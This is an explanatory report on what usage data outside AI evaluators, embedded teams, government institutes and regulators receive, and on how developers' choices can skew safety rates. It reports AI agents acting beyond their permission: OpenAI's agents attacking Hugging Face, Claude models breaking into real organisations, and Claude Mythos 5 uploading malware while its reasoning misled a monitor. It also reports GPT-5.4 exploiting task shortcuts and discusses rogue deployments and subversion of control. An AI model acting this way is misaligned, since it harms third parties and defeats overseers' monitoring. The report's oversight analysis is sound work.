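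Secure hardware also has limits. Cheu and colleagues say that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the time a computation takes, and they assume that the chip's manufacturer isn't colluding with the operator. The hardware also can't verify that the data it receives is complete. If Facebook had calculated its table this way, the proof would have been valid even though half of the US users were missing.

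### Choosing between the three

Each approach fixes a different part of the problem and requires a different kind of trust.

| | Noisy statistics | Synthetic sessions | Evaluator's test at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error it can reduce | Mix of sessions | Mix, and some of the error within each kind | Both |
| Privacy | Provable; weaker for people with many sessions | Provable with private methods; otherwise depends on the tables | Logs stay with the developer; repeated counts need noise |
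| Accuracy on rare events | Good for fixed questions with one session per user; otherwise poor | Unmeasured for agents, probably poor | Potentially the best, if the sample is large and the grader accurate |
| Cost | Probably the lowest once the system exists | Training or generation, then checks against real sessions | Probably the highest: a new replay and staff time for each test |
| Taken on trust | The developer counted the right sessions and labelled them correctly | The same, and the sessions behave like real ones | The developer ran the right test on the right sessions and didn't train on it |

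Noisy statistics are the most practical option today. Google has published them from millions of conversations, and a small table of permission modes, credentials and irreversible actions would need little noise. Synthetic agent sessions are useful for practice, but nobody has shown that they give accurate rates of misbehaviour. A better way to forecast a rare failure would be for the developer to run the evaluator's test on real logs, provided that outsiders can check how the developer ran it.

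An evaluator could use all three in sequence. Noisy tables would show which sessions the test should cover, and synthetic sessions would let the evaluator find faults in the grader before the developer ran the final version on real logs. The developer could also publish a few basic totals from a separate system, such as the number of sessions each month. Facebook's missing users were discovered through a second set of figures, and a mismatch with these totals could likewise reveal that the developer had left sessions out.

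## What usage data do embedded evaluators and government institutes get?

The easiest way to check that a developer ran a test on the right sessions is to place an evaluator inside the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. None is known to have access to customers' sessions. Some can see trajectories from the company's own agents, but most of the trajectories described so far come from training.

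That limits how much they can help with realism. When OpenAI's programmers use Codex at work, the trajectories contain real requests, code and accidents. Training also produces trajectories, often called rollouts, but the developer chooses the tasks. A rollout can show how a model misbehaves, but it's a poor guide to what people ask an agent to do.

In the table, "none listed" means the published list of what the evaluators receive does not include customer data. "Undisclosed" means the public terms do not specify whether they receive it.

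| Arrangement | Customer usage data | Internal agent trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, with four companies (May 2026) | None listed | Undisclosed; the companies described their internal use |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | None listed | Yes, from the incident |
| Anthropic's query pilot, with METR and two university groups (August 2026) | Aggregate results only | No |
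| METR's team inside Anthropic (October 2026) | Reportedly off limits | Probably, but undisclosed |
| SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) | None listed | Yes, from training; everyday staff use undisclosed |
| METR at OpenAI (November 2026) | None listed | Yes, from one training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (November 2026) | None listed | Undisclosed; works on training runs |
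| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | None listed | Undisclosed |
| UK and US government institutes | None reported | None reported beyond their own tests |

### What four companies gave METR

The broadest of these exercises produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

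Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR's progress report (METR, 2025) had already proposed combining capability tests and real-world impacts with information requested from the companies.

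METR's summary of what it received does not list a sample of staff sessions. A company's description of its internal use could still help a test builder, for example by revealing that agents often work overnight. But a convincing test also needs details that such a description couldn't provide, such as what the agent's working folder looks like by morning.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve its reports.

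The companies could also leave the pilot unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions.

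These terms would cause more trouble for usage statistics than for a general judgement about risk. Suppose five companies calculate how often the agents their staff use act without permission, and the company with the highest rate withdraws. The average of the other four would be too low, and nobody outside the project would know. An evaluator who publishes such figures would at least need to say how many companies originally took part.

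METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied more on documents. For the first, in 2025, METR listed the public evidence that Anthropic had cited, which included the observed behaviour of deployed models. In a later review about automated research, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use that material to find a gap in the reasoning, but would need the sessions or an independent way to query them to find a mistake in the underlying counts.

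### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the access is meant to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

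News reports disagree about how Anthropic restricts customer data. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* say the METR team cannot access it. CNA and UA.News instead say Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's publications, along with legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

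Both versions could be correct. Someone with broad access to internal tools will sometimes come across customer data, perhaps in an incident report, so Anthropic has a reason to restrict publication even if it doesn't grant access to that data. Clubic also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check. A rule that only restricted publication wouldn't need that exception. METR therefore probably can't browse customers' sessions, though it may see some in passing.

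Access equal to an employee's might not include those sessions anyway, since few Anthropic employees can read even flagged conversations. The term "employee-level access" is therefore imprecise, because different employees have different access.

If Anthropic's risk teams can read the sessions of the company's own staff, the METR team probably can too. It could use them to see how agents behave over long jobs with real credentials. But like OpenAI's staff sessions, these sessions wouldn't show how often agents act unsafely for customers.

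METR's only known access to data about Anthropic's customers was through the query pilot, in which Anthropic ran METR's questions on Claude Code conversations for its productivity study and returned aggregate results. An embedded METR employee could in principle also check the sampling code and watch Anthropic's staff run a query, without reading customers' conversations. METR would then have to take less of Anthropic's count on trust, but the published terms don't mention such checks.

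### The lower tiers and the November assessment

METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR has similar publication rights and broader access.

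SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Statistics on how often people ask about dangerous biology might help the review, but Anthropic hasn't said whether SecureBio will receive any.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models and test them adversarially. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could access and how it would report its findings. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR accepts model access and tokens from AI companies but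 no payment for its work.

In a separate project between mid-August and late October, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

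Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help others go faster. That argument is weaker for most of the statistics a test builder needs. For example, a competitor would learn little about training a model from the share of tool calls that fail, although it might learn something about the product's customers.

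### What OpenAI's four evaluators can see

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It promised them some of the internal resources that its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. OpenAI says the access depends on what each evaluation needs, so an evaluator may not get everything on this list.

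METR has the clearest access to trajectories. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which cover checkpoints, rollouts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records for that run. METR can set its own priorities within those limits. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors.

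These records could help METR find behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, but they all come from a single run and don't show how often customers connect a production database or turn off approval. For example, METR could discover that a model tends to delete other people's files but not be able to estimate how many customers' files it will delete.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will investigate whether models subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned and under control. One of the team's four questions is whether this happens during internal deployment, meaning OpenAI's own use of the models. To answer it, Apollo needs records of real agent work.

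The published terms are less clear about usage records than about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and queries to intermediate checkpoints. For the first stage of the work, OpenAI also promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Apollo will get a random sample of staff sessions.

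The sample matters because flagged sessions don't show what the monitor missed. Suppose OpenAI's staff run 100,000 agent sessions, the monitor flags 50, and Apollo finds that all 50 are harmless. Apollo still can't conclude that no model attempted subversion. If it also read 1,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random and found no attempts, there could still be up to about 300 among the rest (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to about 10, it would have to read 30,000 and find none. Six people can't read that many in four months, so they would need an automated grader whose accuracy they had checked.

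The company Goodfire will analyse training runs. Its tools examine what happens inside a model rather than what users do with it, so customer records would probably matter less to this work than to the others. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

Transluce has the task closest to test realism. It will examine whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training are good enough and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, look for what is missing or could be improved. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

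Transluce could find some gaps just by reading the evaluations. For example, it could see if none of them continued past the point where a harness compacts the conversation. But it couldn't tell how serious that gap was without knowing how many real sessions go that far. A few tables from OpenAI's logs would help, and Transluce wouldn't have to read any customer's session.

### When the records are incomplete

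An evaluator with a right to trajectories still has to check that none are missing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident on site at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days but needed six, spread over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

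The investigators praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI left out the transcripts deliberately. The investigators could notice the gaps because they were reconstructing one event, in which each agent's actions had to fit with the others'. A missing block of ordinary customer sessions would be less obvious, so an evaluator would need separate totals to detect it.

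### The argument over scope

Critics compare OpenAI's programme with a pledge that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but says they don't meet that commitment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce also considers its access well short of an employee's.

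*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why Apollo Research wants more access. It argues that the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testers who receive only the final version can't examine the internal use or the procedures. This is a strong argument for access to internal trajectories, but a weaker one for access to customers' sessions, which come after release and contain a different mix of tasks.

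Under the agreement, Apollo can investigate only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot further. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer its question about internal deployment at all. Researchers at Nightingale also think Apollo might not reach a definitive result.

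OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, with longer engagements to follow. It says the four evaluators have deep access suited to each assessment, and that it is supporting them with staff and computing power. A company has reason to start small, since it must work out how to protect secrets before it opens more systems. But OpenAI's own simulations already use tens of thousands of staff sessions, so the records for a broader internal study exist, and its researchers know how to process them.

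### The argument over publication

The companies have also disagreed with evaluators about who controls the reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI supported "editorial independence". But in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

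Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its negotiations. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would approve newer partners' reports until they had an established relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

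The later agreements are better for evaluators than those early demands. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something that Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

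A redaction rule for usage data would need to distinguish individual records from aggregate statistics. Almost nobody objects to hiding a customer's name or code. But if "customer data" also includes statistics computed from many customers, a developer could redact the share of sessions with automatic approval on the same grounds. An evaluator could then say only that a test suite was unrepresentative, without giving the figure that other test builders need to correct theirs. The public descriptions of METR's terms at Anthropic don't specify whether "customer data" includes these statistics.

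Evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR has asked for private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of access limits and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators depend on companies for access and know that they give something up to get it. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September doesn't resolve this, because it requires independent evaluation without specifying how evaluators should conduct it.

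### What government institutes receive

Governments have tested unreleased models for longer than the embedded programmes have existed. In November 2024, the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute had signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since succeeded the US institute, and the UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

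The institutes mostly receive access to models and products. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes among its outside testers and said that third-party assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. OpenAI describes its external testing in general as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. This gives testers more freedom but leaves them to decide what realistic use looks like.

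CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user, is the most detailed public example. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access, used it to understand the system's architecture, and then attacked the released product. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

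CAISI didn't need customers' sessions to prove that the attack was possible, but it would need usage data to estimate how many people the attack could affect. In a hypothetical example, an attack that succeeds 50% of the time would compromise 5 sessions in every 100,000 if one session in 10,000 encounters it, but only 0.05 if one in a million does. The security flaw should be fixed either way, but without that data, an estimate of real harm could be wrong by a factor of 100.

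Neither institute is known to have reported receiving customer usage data from a developer. The British institute apparently had to work without such data at least once, since Stein's study of agent tools relied on public download counts. But governments don't always announce what companies share with them, so either institute could have received confidential briefings.

### What the EU can demand

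A voluntary agreement gives an institute only what the developer offers, but the EU can compel some disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. A developer that refuses a request or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual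 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but not records of customers' use. Article 91 is more promising, because "any additional information" could include usage statistics. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so the Commission could argue that it can't judge whether a test suite is adequate without knowing what the suite was meant to represent.

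If the Commission asked for the 72-cell table proposed earlier, the developer would probably have to compute it, since few companies are likely to keep one ready. The developer might object that the Commission can ask only for information that already exists, or that the table goes beyond what is necessary. A request for whole sessions would be harder to justify, because the Commission could answer many of the same questions with a less intrusive table.

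The Commission is not known to have used either power to obtain usage data. The AI Office might also need help deciding what to ask for. METR already gives it technical assistance, and an expert who had built agent tests would know which combinations of conditions matter.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

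Under the code, developers should give enough independent evaluators free access for monitoring after release. This covers the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where one exists, and a version with the fewest safety measures. Such access would help evaluators grade the model, but not find out how customers use it.

Under the code, developers should test models in conditions that match their expected use, for example with equivalent tools. The code also lists privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a model after release. A developer could therefore follow the code by using its own logs to design tests and giving outsiders access only to the model. Those outsiders could not check how well the developer's tests matched expected use.

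### State laws in the US

American states have concentrated on audits and disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent third-party evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. This disclosure doesn't give the evaluators data.

Illinois's audit law and California's registry of auditors concern who examines a developer and whether the examination is required, but for test realism it matters more which records an auditor can demand. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without seeing any customer sessions. If the plan says "test the agent on representative tasks", the auditor could confirm compliance after finding a document that calls the tasks representative. To check whether they are, the auditor would need at least each kind of task's share of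 actual use.

Lawsuits may produce records sooner than audits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case reaches discovery, the state could request agent trajectories from those incidents. The trajectories would be valuable for building difficult tests, but evaluators couldn't calculate an incident rate from them without knowing the number of ordinary sessions. The copyright plaintiffs solved that problem by obtaining a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, and their lawyers have probably had access to far more conversations than any outside safety evaluator.

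### A model from social media law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides the kind of access that AI evaluators lack. It lets researchers obtain non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data is for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and whether the platforms' measures against them work.

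The researchers apply to a national regulator rather than to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to answer the researchers' question, and the regulator decides.

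If this procedure covered agents, the developer would no longer make some important decisions. A research group could request the share of coding sessions that had both automatic approval and live credentials, and the regulator would decide whether the request was justified. The developer could propose providing a table with added noise instead of the sessions themselves, but it couldn't choose a more convenient research group or leave the project quietly as companies could in METR's pilot.

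However, Article 40 covers only designated services, and the law was written for platforms. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. Designating that search function wouldn't necessarily cover Codex, and a coding agent sold mostly to businesses might never reach the threshold. Some evaluators would also struggle to qualify. A nonprofit might count as a research organisation, but a firm that developers pay for testing probably wouldn't be independent of commercial interests.

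The procedure also doesn't let researchers run experiments. They could use the data to learn how people used last month's agent, but couldn't require the company to replay those sessions with an unreleased model. To allow that, an AI law would need to let an approved evaluator submit a test for the developer to run, with someone present to check the sampling and the grader.

Researchers with a legal right to data may still not receive it. The DSA's rules on access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025, more than a year and a half after the law began to apply in full. Researchers already had a right to access public data on large platforms, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing that access.

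## Can developers be trusted to judge how realistic their own tests are?

AI agents have no equivalent of Article 40, so outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's claim that its tests resemble real use. The developer gains from a reassuring answer, because it can release the model sooner and has less to explain to customers and regulators. A reassuring answer can also matter to investors, and in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market debut ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The developer also chooses which traffic and weeks to sample, what to leave out, how to grade the replies and which results to publish. Each of these choices can change the reported rate, even if the developer says nothing false.

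### How reasonable choices can lower a rate

The table uses the coding agent from the first example, which was unsafe in 0.1% of short supervised edits and 4% of long unattended runs. A hypothetical developer makes four choices, and each row adds one choice to those before it.

| Choice | Long runs in the sample | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every session, with a perfect grader | 5% | 0.295% |
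| Leave out business customers | 3% | 0.217% |
| Sample only the last two weeks of December | 2% | 0.178% |
| Use a grader that catches 80% of unsafe sessions | 2% | 0.142% |
| Publish only the half graded as serious | 2% | 0.071% |

The published rate is about a quarter of the real one, yet the developer could defend each choice behind it. Contracts may rule out business data, December may be the latest month available, no grader is perfect, and readers care most about serious cases. Such choices can also raise a rate. Bias can enter when someone tries several reasonable options, sees the results and keeps the one that looks best, perhaps without noticing the bias.

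What the grader can see may matter even more than it did in this example. Access to the model's reasoning made OpenAI's WildChat forecasts somewhat more accurate, but it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic tested that monitor on the transcript of an incident in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 kept claiming that its surroundings were simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

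Outside evaluators also have to make such choices. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, according to OpenAI.

Some gaps in the records are accidents. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters didn't run on chats with about 50,000 outside contractors, who produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. Anyone counting the flags would have found none from these contractors and could have reported that in good faith.

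### The choices in OpenAI's simulation study

Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT is a useful test case because they disclosed many of their choices. Besides Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, they left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process.

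Most of these exclusions protect privacy or have a practical cause, but they could still change the rates. People may use a temporary chat for a subject they don't want on record, and they often attach a file when they want substantial work done. The paper doesn't report how much traffic each exclusion removed, so readers can't estimate the effect. It does warn that the rates best represent the filtered traffic.

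OpenAI was stricter about the time window, committing in advance to measure GPT-5.4's real behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release. This prevented the researchers from picking a favourable fortnight, which matters because rates vary so much from week to week.

OpenAI changed its forecasts after the release. It registered a first set with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same behaviours, window and statistical tests. The researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

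When they did look, they found two mistakes in the registered figures, both of which favoured simulation. One had made the competing forecasts, from OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, Challenging Prompts, weaker than they should have been. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

| Stage | Simulation better than GPT-5.2's old rates | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
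|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

People who want a good result often stop looking for mistakes once they get it. The researchers kept looking and published corrections that weakened the results for their own method, which is evidence of good faith. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they also warn against treating the last result in the table as confirmation, even though it passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

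The opening pages are more flattering than the full results. The abstract reports that simulation outperformed forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, but omits that assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates worked slightly better on average. The opening figure compares the methods only on behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. OpenAI didn't hide the omitted result or the 21-fold error, since both are in the main text.

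### What an outsider could check

An outsider can compare the paper with the registry and recalculate the scores from the published rates. Putting the wrong figure of 74 back into the calculation reproduces the April score against GPT-5.2's old rates almost exactly, so the typing error explains the whole difference between that score and the final one.

The paper's dates are slightly inconsistent. The measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. But the paper says the first registration was made on 6 March, before the release. A difference in time zones might explain this, and one day hardly matters for forecasts of a period that began almost a week later. An outside evaluator who received the forecasts directly could have confirmed which came first.

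Outsiders cannot check the rates, because OpenAI published only totals and comparisons. They also cannot confirm that the sample was random, that the graders labelled the replies correctly, or that the researchers knew nothing about the outcomes before 21 April. The public had been using GPT-5.4 for over six weeks by then, so the researchers could have picked up hints about some outcomes from complaints or routine monitoring. Nothing suggests that this influenced the revised forecasts, but readers have to rely on the researchers' own account.

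### METR's review of a staff survey

An evaluator who sees how a developer produced its evidence can find problems that other readers would miss. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

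Anthropic gave METR the survey questions. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might have encouraged lower answers.

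Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, and four then put the chance below 50%. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But following up only with people who gave high answers could only reduce the number of high answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the fifth person never directly answered the question. Anthropic's report still stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

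METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An unreleased model has no such public record, so the developer's own evidence has to be much better. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't.

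### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside check by METR, it discovered that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident from January.

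Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other sources. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the search had found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

That result depends on what Anthropic counts as similar severity and as a sign of internet access, so a less serious intrusion wouldn't contradict it. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak test of the search. A method that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

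Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the test environments had mistakenly given Claude internet access and Claude appeared to believe it was attacking simulated targets. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The July explanation was more favorable to Anthropic, but the company corrected it publicly and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

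The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* praises the disclosure as unusually specific. It also points out that legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A company that searches less thoroughly may therefore have less to report.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. It could therefore examine how Anthropic searched as well as what the search found. METR isn't known to have published any findings on the incidents yet. Its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

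### Meta's election studies

Meta tried a closer partnership with outsiders before the 2020 US election, inviting a team of academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

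Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement in *Science* as "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what data existed, but the academics could only ask for data they had heard about. He advised against using the project as a model for future partnerships. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could have the same problem if nobody told it which logs existed.

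One study found that replacing Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one for three months had little effect on people's political attitudes. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the "usual" feed differed from the one people saw at other times. The academics could have measured everything correctly and still produced a result that doesn't apply to Facebook outside an election.

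### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to want a large role in judging their tests. They know the product best. An outsider who saw a sudden rise in failed tool calls, for example, might not know that a partner's service was down that week. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it already held them and had the staff and computing power.

Developers also suffer when their forecasts are wrong. If a coding agent deletes far more files than its developer expected, customers may leave, and the engineers will have spent their time on the wrong problems. A numerical forecast can also be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike a general assurance that a model is safe. OpenAI's check after release found the 21-fold error, and Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method.

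However, the check is less independent than it looks because OpenAI used the same graders and exclusions as in the forecast. Suppose the true rates are 30 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 in real use, and the grader misses half of all failures. OpenAI would record 15 and 10. The multiplicative error is 1.5 either way, so the check can't reveal that both recorded rates are half the true ones. Freezing the grader was still the right decision, but it means OpenAI's median error of 1.5 measures how well the simulation predicts the rates the graders record, which may differ from the true rates.

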